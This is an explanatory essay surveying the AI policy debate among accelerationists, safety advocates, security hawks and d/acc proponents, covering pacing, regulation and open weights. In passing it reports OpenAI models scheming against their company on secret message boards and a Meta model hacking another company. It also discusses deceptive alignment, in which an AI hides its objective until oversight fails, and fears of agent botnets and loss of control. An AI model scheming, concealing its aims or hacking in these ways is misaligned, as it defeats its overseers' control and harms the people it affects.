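# Accelerationists, safety advocates and national AI strategy: the camps, their arguments, and the prospects for deterrence and nonproliferation

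## The dispute and the terms it uses

The people who shape AI policy disagree about how fast companies should build the most capable systems, what main danger those systems pose, and whether rival states can restrain one another. The argument began in the 1990s among a few enthusiasts on a mailing list. By the autumn of 2026 it had become a public dispute between the heads of leading American AI companies and the president of the United States. In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed. Two days later President Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, as Stanciuc reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026).

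Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, counted three such refusals in three days, and Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributed them to Trump's view of AI as a contest with China. On 30 November, Amodei and Altman renewed their calls, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Four days later, at a chip factory in Phoenix, Trump repeated that "whoever wins SI wins" (SI is his abbreviation for "super intelligence"), but he now conceded that the technology "might be too super" and that some care was needed (transcript in RealClearPolitics, *Trump Warns*, 2026).

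### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the weights can run it. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Definitions differ, so two people may disagree about when AGI will arrive only because they mean different things by it. *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (Webster, 2025) uses the phrase "human-level intelligence". Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. However, on 29 September 2026 Trump ordered executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law permits, according to IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly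 Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026), so in a White House document the term may refer to an ordinary chatbot.

Loss of control means that AI systems pursue ends that people did not choose and can no longer correct. The usual worry is about a system with the wrong aims. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman wrote in their November essay that even a perfectly aligned AI, one with the right aims, may escape human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding.

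A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let one actor impose its will on all others. Webster reports that one camp believes the first country to reach AGI will gain such a lead. In this view, AGI brings a burst of productivity, and the country puts the gains into better AI, which extends its lead until no rival can catch up. Webster adds that if this belief is right, a country about to lose the race has reason to act before it loses, perhaps violently.

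Deterrence means preventing an act by making the other side expect that it will fail or bring it more harm than gain. Nuclear deterrence aims to prevent an attack, but some strategists want to use deterrence in AI to prevent the bid for dominance itself. Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous AI capabilities, or the chips and model weights behind them, from spreading to more actors. Verification is how each party to an agreement checks that the others are keeping it. Without it, a state that slows down has only its rival's word that the rival is doing the same. Deterrence also depends on detection, because a state can't punish a project it hasn't noticed.

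### How a private argument became a political one

The two sides have a common origin, and people who shared the safety advocates' fears did much to build the companies those advocates now want to restrain. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* starts the story around 1995 with the Extropians, a mailing list of technological optimists. (Justen discloses working for a journalism centre that takes money from Coefficient Giving, by Justen's account the largest funder of AI safety work.) One Extropian, the teenager Eliezer Yudkowsky, declared in 1998 that the interim meaning of life was to get as fast as possible to the "Singularity", the point at which machine intelligence far surpasses ours. Within a few years he was working on how to make such a machine benevolent, and he never found an answer that satisfied him. In 2010 he introduced the founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, to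 the investor Peter Thiel, who gave them their first major investment. OpenAI was founded in 2015 because its backers did not trust Google with the technology, and some of OpenAI's senior staff, who had come to distrust OpenAI, started Anthropic in 2021.

Few outsiders noticed the dispute until OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risk, published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause training for at least six months on any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Musk signed it, but as Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) pointed out, the heads of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not. Yudkowsky thought the letter far too weak and wrote in *TIME* that everyone should shut the work down, if necessary by an air strike on a rogue data centre.

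Later that year the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed this one, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of the field's current methods. Unlike the March letter, which would have required the companies to stop some of their work, the statement committed them to nothing in particular. Still, it gave legislators a list of eminent names behind a claim that had until then sounded like science fiction.

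Technology investors answered within months. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, had been growing on Twitter since late 2022, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen popularized a version of it in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. In *An AI Agenda for a New Era*, a memo for the Washington think tank Third Way, Sexton identifies the central claim, which is that slowing AI causes deaths that AI would have prevented, so delay through regulation is "a form of murder". Researchers on bias and discrimination raised a different objection, asking why speculative catastrophes should draw attention away from harm that automated systems were already causing.

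Both sides then went into government, but the accelerationists got closer to the president. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became Trump's AI adviser, and Vice President JD Vance had earlier co-founded an investment firm with Andreessen's backing. On the safety side, Paul Christiano, who helped devise one of the main techniques for training chatbots and has long written about their dangers, became head of safety at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body. Justen judged at the end of 2025 that safety advocates held no position of power in the White House. Political spending has since narrowed the gap a little. Andreessen and his allies finance political action committees that support friendly candidates of both parties, and Anthropic now leads an effort to match them, according to *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a who's who of the dispute in the Hong Kong newspaper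 The Standard.

### Why two camps are too few

Many of the main actors are neither doomers nor accelerationists, though Sexton divides the debate into those two camps to recommend a course between them. Musk puts the chance of AI "going bad" at 10 to 20 percent, yet he founded an AI company and spent heavily to elect a president who opposes regulation. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, co-wrote a strategy paper that treats superintelligence as the most precarious technology since the nuclear bomb, and his remedy is deterrence between states. Both examples come from The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*, a September 2026 survey of some twenty executives and politicians.

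Political coalitions don't fit the two-camp view either. When the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a measure to penalise states that regulate AI, the measure's opponents included the populist strategist Steve Bannon and the progressive senator Elizabeth Warren, neither of whom is a follower of Yudkowsky. Hostility to China doesn't distinguish the camps either. Justen observes that both present their policies as ways to beat China. Safety advocates argue that regulation builds trust and so speeds adoption, while their opponents argue for deregulation. Some people would withhold chips from China and others would sell them freely to make the world dependent on American technology, and both groups describe their approach as winning the race.

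Other writers divide the field more finely. The oldest of these accounts still worth reading is Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023), which identifies doomsayers, reformers and warriors. It also offers a useful way to tell them apart by vocabulary, since doomsayers talk about safety, reformers about ethics or integrity, and warriors about security. The most recent attempt to return to two categories comes from the Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group at Georgia Tech, which describes a narrative of danger and a narrative of race, then adds a third of its own. The table below shows where five of these classifications place Altman.

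| Map | People sorted by | Groups | Where Altman falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneier on Security, 2023 | the danger they stress | doomsayers, reformers, warriors | warrior |
| Webster, 2025 | when they expect AGI | sprinters, marathoners, skeptics | sprinter |
| Internet Governance Project, August 2026 | the story they tell | danger, race, market | OpenAI among the firms that tell both of the first two |
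| The New York Times, September 2026 | the speed they want | slow down, speed up, in the middle, shifted | shifted |
| The Standard, September 2026 | the speed they want | doomers, accelerationists, cautious middle | cautious middle |

Altman did change his mind over these years, but that explains only part of the disagreement between the maps, which also sort people by different criteria. Sorting people by the speed they want groups those who reach the same conclusion for incompatible reasons. If they are sorted by forecast instead, people who expect the same thing end up together even when they disagree about what to do. Webster, for example, classes Amodei, Altman and Musk as sprinters, who expect AGI soon, and supposes that if sprinters are right, the United States should go all out to get there first. A year later all three wanted to go slower, so believing that AGI is near evidently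 does not settle whether to hurry.

Webster's third group, the skeptics, who think AGI is decades away if it comes at all and warn of a bubble, has a further problem. He includes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who reject the label. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as important, comparing it to electricity and the internet. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan told Mounk that he expects AI to transform cognitive work on the scale of the industrial revolutions, but over decades, because so much has to go right before a more capable model changes the economy. That view is nearer to that of Webster's marathoners, who expect AI to spread unevenly, one sector at a time.

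The Internet Governance Project makes a stronger claim than others who have mapped the debate. It argues that the two narratives directly conflict, because one requires global cooperation to slow down and the other requires a national sprint, and that anyone who affirms both is incoherent. Its main example is Anthropic, which it says supports an international effort to pace AI while wanting China denied advanced chips. The charge of incoherence seems hasty, because someone may want a lead over China in order to have time to be careful. In his November essay, Amodei asks for both a government power to halt dangerous models and tighter controls on chip exports. The objection does leave a practical problem, since China may see little reason to join a slowdown that its rival has designed to keep it behind.

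The two narratives also share the premise that AI will soon be powerful enough to decide the fate of nations or of the species. The Project's third narrative contradicts this premise. It describes AI as one more product of a digital economy in which American and Chinese firms are entangled, with the same limits from costs and customers as any other product.

### One map, two questions

The camps below can be sorted by their answers to two questions. The first is how powerful AI will become, and how soon. The second is whether the chief danger is the AI itself, a rival state, misuse by criminals or terrorists, or the companies building it.

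- **The safety camp** thinks AI may surpass human abilities, quite possibly within years, and fears the machine first.
- **Accelerationists** expect nearly as much of AI but do not fear it; for them the danger is delay, whether it comes from regulators or from large firms that use regulation to crush small ones, and in Washington they add a Chinese victory.
- **Security hawks** fear a rival state above all, and they split on the first question, some expecting a sprint to AGI and others a long contest over who puts AI to use.
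- **The "normal technology" school** expects large changes over decades and believes that people and institutions will have time to shape them.
- **Skeptics** in the stricter sense, such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in Webster's account, doubt that AGI is anywhere near and worry about wasted capital.
- **Reformers**, Schneier's second faction, care little about forecasts, since their complaint is against companies and public agencies that use biased systems now.
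- **Populists** of the left and right also blame the companies, chiefly over jobs and children, and are divided on how powerful AI will become.
- **The corporate middle**, men like Hassabis and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, expects very capable AI, admits several dangers and avoids ranking them.

The camps don't match the four dangers exactly. The accelerationists are hard to place because their main fear, delay, is not one of the four. Misuse is one of the four, but no camp has it as its main fear. For many people it comes second. Amodei warns of biological weapons, and some of Schneier's warriors worry about terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. The safety camp and the hawks are therefore more likely to agree on misuse than on either camp's main fear.

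People who agree on both questions can still disagree about what to do. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Senator Bernie Sanders both see danger in a few companies controlling AI. Sanders would halt new data centres and tax the leading firms. Zuckerberg has argued for broad access, although he now signals that Meta may hold back its most powerful models. People who mainly fear misuse want to prevent broad access to such models.

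## The case for building faster

Accelerationists want companies to build and release AI quickly, with few rules made in advance. They make several independent arguments for this policy, so a reader can accept one and reject the rest. The main texts are the notes that launched effective accelerationism in 2022, two 2023 essays by Andreessen, posts by Sacks, and an August 2026 essay by Zuckerberg. The writers agree much more about policy than about what AI will become.

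### The appeal to physics

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) starts from thermodynamics. Both names are pseudonyms. Jezos is Guillaume Verdon, whose company Extropic has raised $14.1 million to build a new kind of hardware for generative AI, according to Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*. The paper's argument draws on the physicist Jeremy England's idea of dissipative adaptation, that matter tends to rearrange itself to capture more energy from its surroundings and turn it into entropy, or disorder. Living things do this well, and use more energy as they multiply. Jezos and bayeslord therefore treat evolution as a special case of the principle, and intelligence as a faster form of the same adaptation. They see companies and states as larger organisms that compete for resources. Because capitalism moves resources towards the useful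 ones, they consider it a kind of intelligence too, and argue that people should help it along rather than try to steer it.

Even if the physics is right, this conclusion does not follow. Thermodynamics can be used to predict which way a process tends to run, but not to decide how fast it should go, and the universe's tendency toward an outcome is no reason to bring it about. A reader made this objection in a comment on the original post, using the example of a doctor who declines to treat a cancer because the patient's decaying body will feed the ecosystem.

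Jezos and bayeslord also say they have no particular allegiance to biological life, and Jezos expects intelligence to move into other materials to reach the stars. Andreessen lists both writers among his "patron saints" but insists that technology serves people and that people will remain its masters. The movement's policy arguments do not depend on the physics or on indifference to biological life.

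### Delay costs lives and wealth

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) argues that economic growth comes only from population, natural resources and technology. Because populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, it concludes that only technology can sustain growth forever. Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 percent of its economic value, which means that a delay mostly hurts users. He also calls delay murder because he thinks AI could prevent many deaths, from car crashes to pandemics.

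Andreessen's claims support a policy of maximum speed only if faster work on the most capable models brings the cures sooner and doesn't add much to the chance of a catastrophe. A commentator in Fortune (2023) questioned both assumptions, asking whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in medicine and what Andreessen would say about the lives that AI might end. An accelerationist can answer the first question with Andreessen's description of AI as a universal problem solver. If the same general models will search for drugs and write software, limiting them also limits medicine.

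In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) calls the idea that AI will decide to kill us a category error. He argues that AI is mathematics and code, without the drives that evolution gave to animals, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. But a system can act against its owners, and need to be stopped, without being alive or wanting anything in Andreessen's sense. Platformer, a technology newsletter, points to the revelations of August 2026 that OpenAI's models had schemed against the company on secret message boards for months.

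The charge that delaying AI is murder therefore depends on the danger from AI being small, because if the danger is large, the same reasoning is an argument against haste. The more modest claim that delay does harm still holds. Even Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, accepts it, though he wants the world to be able to pause AI in an emergency.

### Rules made in advance freeze in errors

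Jezos and bayeslord have a better argument about regulation. A regulator works from a simple model of what a rule will do, and society is too complex and changeable for such models to stay right for long. Even perfect surveillance would not fix this, they argue, because any model simple enough for people to read would still leave out too much. Andreessen draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's related point that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among the people closest to the work, and no central planner can collect it. The notes also cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variation in fitness among its members. By analogy, a rule that makes every company do the same thing removes variation and so slows improvement.

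Buterin, though not a follower of the accelerationists, gives the best example of how quickly a rule about AI can become outdated. In 2024 California legislators considered SB-1047, a bill that would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train. By the turn of the year, as Buterin recounts in *d/acc* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a model close in quality to the best for about $6 million, and developers were shifting their spending from training models to running them. The bill's cost threshold suited the models of 2024, but within months it was becoming less useful for deciding which models to test.

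However, fitness in Fisher's theorem means success in reproducing, so the theorem does not show that whatever spreads through a market is good for the people in it. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism. It criticizes accelerationists less for their faith in technology than for their faith in markets, since firms that compete for profit and speed have poor incentives to look after safety. The paper also calls for an economy that does not aim at growth, which is a much larger demand, but one can accept its argument about incentives without accepting that demand.

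The argument also does not count against every rule made in advance. A liability law, which makes those who cause harm pay for it, does not require legislators to guess which models will be dangerous. Buterin prefers liability for this reason and notes that some libertarian economists do too. Liability will not help if the harm is too large for anyone to pay for.

### Safety rules protect incumbents

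Andreessen's June essay also contains the standard version of the regulatory-capture argument, which takes its terms from Prohibition. "Baptists" sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining society, while "bootleggers" made money when the law closed their legal competitors. In AI, Andreessen says, the Baptists are those who honestly expect disaster and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from a cartel of government-approved suppliers. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, and his example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Congress passed it to deal with banks that were too big to fail, and the same banks then grew much larger.

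In October 2025 Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. He also blamed the company for a wave of state legislation that he thought was damaging start-ups.

Regulation can favor big companies, because lawyers and auditors cost a small company a larger share of its income and big companies can afford to help write the rules. How far this applies to AI depends on the rule. A law like SB-1047, which exempted models below a cost threshold, puts its burden on the incumbents. Buterin thought that even Llama 3, Meta's large open-weight model of 2024, probably fell below that threshold.

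The argument also has no bearing on whether the danger exists. Andreessen admits that questioning people's motives is not enough and promises to weigh their arguments, but a page later he returns to motives, calling safety researchers "paid to be doomers". Alan Jacobs, a critic who annotated Andreessen's essay, followed one of the links Andreessen gave as evidence and found researchers already employed at Stanford, who had reported many benefits of AI along with some concerns.

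Judging arguments by the interests of the people who make them has to apply to both sides. Andreessen's firm invests in technology companies, many of which would gain from light rules, and Verdon sells hardware for AI. PPC Land, an online marketing trade publication, counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in Zuckerberg's essay and none of "advertising", although advertising brought Meta $59.36 billion in a single quarter. But critics can attribute almost any proposal to self-interest. When Amodei asks for a government power to halt dangerous models, including his own, an opponent can call it a plan to shut out competitors, and a supporter can call it a sacrifice. The proposal is not evidence of self-interest if the opponent would have made the same accusation whatever Amodei proposed.

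### Open and widely spread AI prevents concentrated power

Zuckerberg expects superintelligence in the next few years, and his greatest fear is that a few institutions will control it. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he imagines that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer. That person would win cases he deserved to lose, but if everyone had such a lawyer, the courts would be fairer than they are now. Similarly, he argues that the sole owner of a superintelligent hacking tool could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, defenders would use it to fix vulnerabilities. He therefore thinks the most dangerous course is for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, even if they do so for responsible reasons.

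This requires that defence keep pace with attack when both sides have the same tools. It may well do so in software, because a company can send a fix to every user within days. But in biology, one person can release a pathogen, and defenders must then develop a vaccine, test it and get it to millions of people. Zuckerberg appears to see this difference. According to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*, he relies on broad access for cybersecurity, but for biological risks he wants governments and other institutions to coordinate on how companies deploy advanced models.

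The balance also requires that no one get far ahead, and Zuckerberg himself acknowledges that a self-improving system might get a hundred times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of power. Running on a small part of the world's computers, it could then outweigh everyone else combined. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that produces a podcast on global risks, Buterin explained that the ratio between the leader and the rest stays the same if every AI grows exponentially, but widens if growth is faster than exponential.

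A toy model shows how a small lead can grow when AI speeds up AI research. Two laboratories start with capabilities of 1.1 and 1. If each grows in proportion to its capability, the leader stays 10 percent ahead. If each instead grows in proportion to the square of its capability, because better AI also does better research, the leader's capability becomes infinite in a finite time, when the follower's has reached only 11. No real laboratory will reach infinity, but the model shows that rough equality today need not last.

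Zuckerberg replies that several laboratories might reach self-improvement at about the same time, and that Meta and others should build enough computing capacity to devote most of it to people's own goals and still spend enough on self-improvement to stay competitive. It is hard to see what would hold the companies to that division, since he has already said that any company that gives self-improvement too little computing power will fall behind, which would put each under pressure to give it more.

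Zuckerberg also argues that billions of people will adopt personal agents only if the agents serve them faithfully, and that mass adoption would therefore show that developers had solved alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the aims people intend. But people often adopt products they have no good reason to trust. And a self-improving system, which he says directs its own goals, would differ from the agents people had tried. Platformer objects that he has redefined safety as a question of who holds power, when the older question was whether anyone can control the systems.

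Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future* instead questions whether an agent supplied by one of the world's largest platforms gives its user control over AI. Open-weight models give users more control than Meta's own services do, because users can run them without the company's permission. Zuckerberg promises to release some of these models and opposes restrictions on foreign ones. But he supports export controls on chips to slow foreign laboratories, so he does not want the same balance of power among states that he recommends among individuals.

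### Problems are found and fixed by use

Accelerationists also doubt that anyone can make a technology safe before people use it. Under the Precautionary Principle, a new technology must wait until its makers can show it is safe. Andreessen blames this principle for stopping the spread of civilian nuclear power and thinks it would have prevented nearly all progress since fire. Zuckerberg says open-source software has proved more secure because more people look for its faults and can fix them.

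Learning of this kind works if someone notices the failure, the damage is limited, and there is time to correct the fault before it recurs. Many AI failures meet these conditions. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reported that Zuckerberg published his essay days after a Meta model had hacked another company. An accelerationist could fairly count the hack as a fault that came to light through use and did tolerable damage.

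If the first failure is irreversible, people will learn from it too late. Zuckerberg says of biological weapons that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so, and that policy should change if harmful examples begin to appear. That record comes from a period when such work took rare skills, so it would be a less reliable guide if models supplied those skills. The first harmful example might also be an epidemic. Open release makes correction even harder, because a company cannot recall downloaded weights the way it can withdraw a faulty service.

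Andreessen answers that such fears are unscientific, because the people who hold them don't say what observation would prove them wrong or how we would know that danger was near. It is reasonable to ask safety advocates for this, but the demand doesn't establish that trial and error is safe, which is also a claim about a case nobody has observed. In practice, Zuckerberg does not rely on use alone. He proposes that laboratories give the government copies of new models during training, so that engineers can strengthen critical systems before release, and Meta is giving its board the power to approve safety criteria for each model.

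### The same policy from different forecasts

Zuckerberg, Jezos and bayeslord expect machines far more capable than people and welcome them. Sacks supports much the same policy for nearly the opposite reason. In August 2025 he wrote on X that the "doomer" story, in which one model would improve itself and leave the others behind, had failed. He said the leading models were performing about equally and their makers kept overtaking one another, though he acknowledged that this could change.

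Andreessen's position is harder to classify. In the manifesto he expects an intelligence "takeoff", but in the June essay he calls AI a computer program like any other. These claims are compatible if he means that AI will become immensely capable but never act against its owners. Jacobs suspects he is being inconsistent, since he credits AI with infinite patience and compassion when he praises it but describes it as mere code when others fear it.

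These differences affect how each of them would respond to evidence of danger. If one laboratory pulled far ahead by letting its AI improve itself, Sacks would lose his main reason for calm. Zuckerberg would also be alarmed, but under his theory, the right response would be to go faster and build more computing capacity for everyone else. If a system escaped its owners' control, that would refute Andreessen's claim that people will always be in charge, but Sacks could still treat it as a fault for engineers to fix. Jezos need not be troubled even by proof that machines will replace us, because he regards attachment to the human form as a prejudice.

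Zuckerberg's position has shifted slightly. In August he warned that slowing American releases by even a month could put the country's lead at risk, but he has recently hinted that Meta may hold back some models.

### Defensive acceleration

Buterin agrees with the accelerationists that technology has done far more good than harm, and with safety advocates that superintelligence could kill people or permanently disempower them. He set out his alternative in November 2023 in an essay, "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) described as a response to Andreessen. He calls it d/acc, where the "d" stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential. "Differential" means speeding up some technologies ahead of others. He argues that developers should first build technologies that protect people without giving more power to a central authority.

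Buterin's case for building defences is as much political as technical. He argues that free societies do best where defence is easy, and that where attack is easy, people end up either in constant conflict or under whoever is strong enough to protect them. He therefore disagrees with accelerationists who would simply give powerful tools to everyone. Zuckerberg expects wide distribution to favour defenders, but Buterin thinks somebody has to build the defences, and that spreading AI without them avoids one dictatorship but leaves everyone exposed to catastrophe or to the next would-be protector.

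He illustrates the idea with an imagined epidemic in 2042. Laboratories sequence the virus at once, a software update lets cheap air testers detect it, and open-source instructions for a vaccine follow within weeks. At first most people rely on filtered air. Then about 60 percent follow a basic protocol of wearing a mask when the tester beeps and staying at home after a positive test. Each case then leads to fewer than one new case, and the outbreak dies out without a lockdown order. His other fields are cybersecurity, physical defence and the defence of public information against manipulation.

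The criticism that Buterin found most compelling came from the safety camp. It argued that if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, there is no time to build the defensive technologies he proposed, and someone must also slow the dangerous work. In *d/acc*, he replied by asking which restraints would do the least harm if that forecast were right.

He begins with liability, and would place much of it on users because they decide what an AI does. Since many users could not pay for a disaster, he would extend it to the companies that build models or offer them as services. He also suggests that if an AI hacks equipment during a catastrophe, the equipment's owners should be liable for the damage, which would give hospitals, laboratories and data centres a strong reason to secure their systems now.

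If Vitalik Buterin became convinced that liability was too weak, he would want a way to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. One design would put a trusted component in industrial AI hardware, but not in consumer devices. The hardware would stop unless it received three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would apply to every device at once, so nobody could keep some running while the others stopped. In December 2025, when Senator Sanders called for a moratorium on data centres, Buterin argued for preparing such a "pause button" instead of slowing development now, according to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call To Pause AI*.

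A government that adopted d/acc would therefore fund air filtration, vaccines and secure software, and would require the makers of AI chips to build in a switch for use only as a last resort. The switch is in tension with decentralization because it would give three institutions a veto over nearly all advanced computing. Buterin accepts this because the switch would burden developers little until someone used it. He is less confident about the armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster. Governments usually exempt their own militaries from safety rules, and liability law does not apply to them.

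## The case for slowing or stopping

The safety camp agrees with most accelerationists that AI will become extremely powerful, and for that reason wants to hold it back. It argues that AI systems may soon exceed human ability, that no known method ensures such systems will do what people want, that a failure could be irreversible, and that competing companies will not wait for someone to find a method. This argument depends on all four claims, so a critic has to refute only one, whereas the accelerationists' arguments stand separately.

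### The argument from loss of control

People who expect AI to surpass us soon point out that it already does much of the work of building AI. Claude, Anthropic's model, reportedly accounted for more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and the fear is that AI will improve faster than people can check it. The process is still incomplete because no system yet designs its successors without people, according to Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*. Marcus disputes this part of the argument because he doubts that AGI is near, and Narayanan and Kapoor dispute it because they expect slow change.

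The claim about method starts from the fact that developers do not write a model's aims into it. They adjust its weights until its answers score well, and many different aims could produce the same answers. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) develop the point in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by comparing training with evolution. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because sugar provides energy, and people then invented sweeteners that provide none. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that a superintelligence built with present techniques would pursue aims that nobody chose, and that everyone would die as a result. Their colleague Aaron Scher makes the same forecast in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026).

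Testing may not reveal that an AI has the wrong objective. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, explain that such an AI would have an incentive to hide its objective until people could no longer interfere. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Jha and colleagues add that, as a result, someone who fears a takeover may consider it undesirable to make a model more reliable in daily use, for instance by reducing its false statements, because this also makes the model more competent.

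Andreessen denies that software has aims of its own, and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers the fear of an unstoppable takeover overblown. Amodei's disagreement is narrower. In an earlier essay, he called the idea that a powerful AI would single-mindedly pursue a narrow goal a hidden assumption. A participant in a LessWrong discussion, *on the adolescence of technology*, replied that it is a conclusion people have argued for carefully. Today's models can't settle the matter, because people can still check most of what these models do.

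This argument differs from an ordinary case for product safety because the harm could be irreversible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Humanity could recover from that. Extinction would require AI to have further abilities, and the safety camp's case for those rests only on inference. Zuckerberg would dispute this step, since he expects many competing AIs to hold any single one in check.

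The companies' own conduct supports the claim about competition most strongly. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) explains that each week one company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and take its customers, investors and researchers. In 2025 OpenAI revised its safety rules so that it could relax them if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety, in what he calls a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. He doesn't think this is enough, and also asks for legislation.

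### Prohibition, pacing and staying ahead

People who accept all four claims still draw three different policies from them.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Yudkowsky and Soares also want an international ban. Such a ban would not take away existing products. 80,000 Hours points out that if companies stopped building anything more powerful tomorrow, people could still use ChatGPT as they do now.

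More than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier" in late July 2026. They wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI if that ever became necessary, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented the letter as a demand to slow down, which went further than the request. OpenAI endorsed the letter and placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

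Six weeks later Amodei wrote that the time had come. He gave two reasons: AI's growing part in its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face described below. He thinks the pause that people proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Now, he believes, an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

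- Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee. They would have offices, badges and company laptops, as Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, describes.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, so far as each can verify it.

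In November he proposed that a law include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Companies would keep training models under these limits. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

Some people want to keep the most careful developers in the lead. They argue that someone will build the technology anyway, so it matters who builds it first, and that a careful leader can influence other developers and use its lead to do safety work. Amodei also holds a version of this view, which is why pacing and staying ahead are hard to separate in practice. He denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but he admits that a company at the front speeds up the whole field.

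### Should a careful company stop?

This last policy has divided the safety camp. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #81*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, that a researcher, Jacob Coxon, announced on 9 September that he had resigned from Anthropic because AI could cause human extinction, and that public attention to the risk surged. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's record IPO, the Center published the "MisAnthropic Statement". Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. At least 80 people signed at first, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), and more than 1,000 had signed within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Not all of them want a ban, since some supporters of faster progress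 also signed.

The writer Scott Alexander has made the main case for careful companies carrying on, against a strategy he calls SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises and criticises that case in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. By his account, Alexander thinks a global pause would be best but probably won't happen. Without one, Alexander argues, survival will depend on whether the people at the leading companies understand the danger, so a campaign that persuades the ones who do to leave makes survival less likely. Mowshowitz answers that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and that resignations obviously do work as a way of raising the alarm.

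Alexander's argument is weaker against a conditional pause. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one company stop its capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if no one follows. The company would lose some time but keep its people and influence. Irving concedes that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding.

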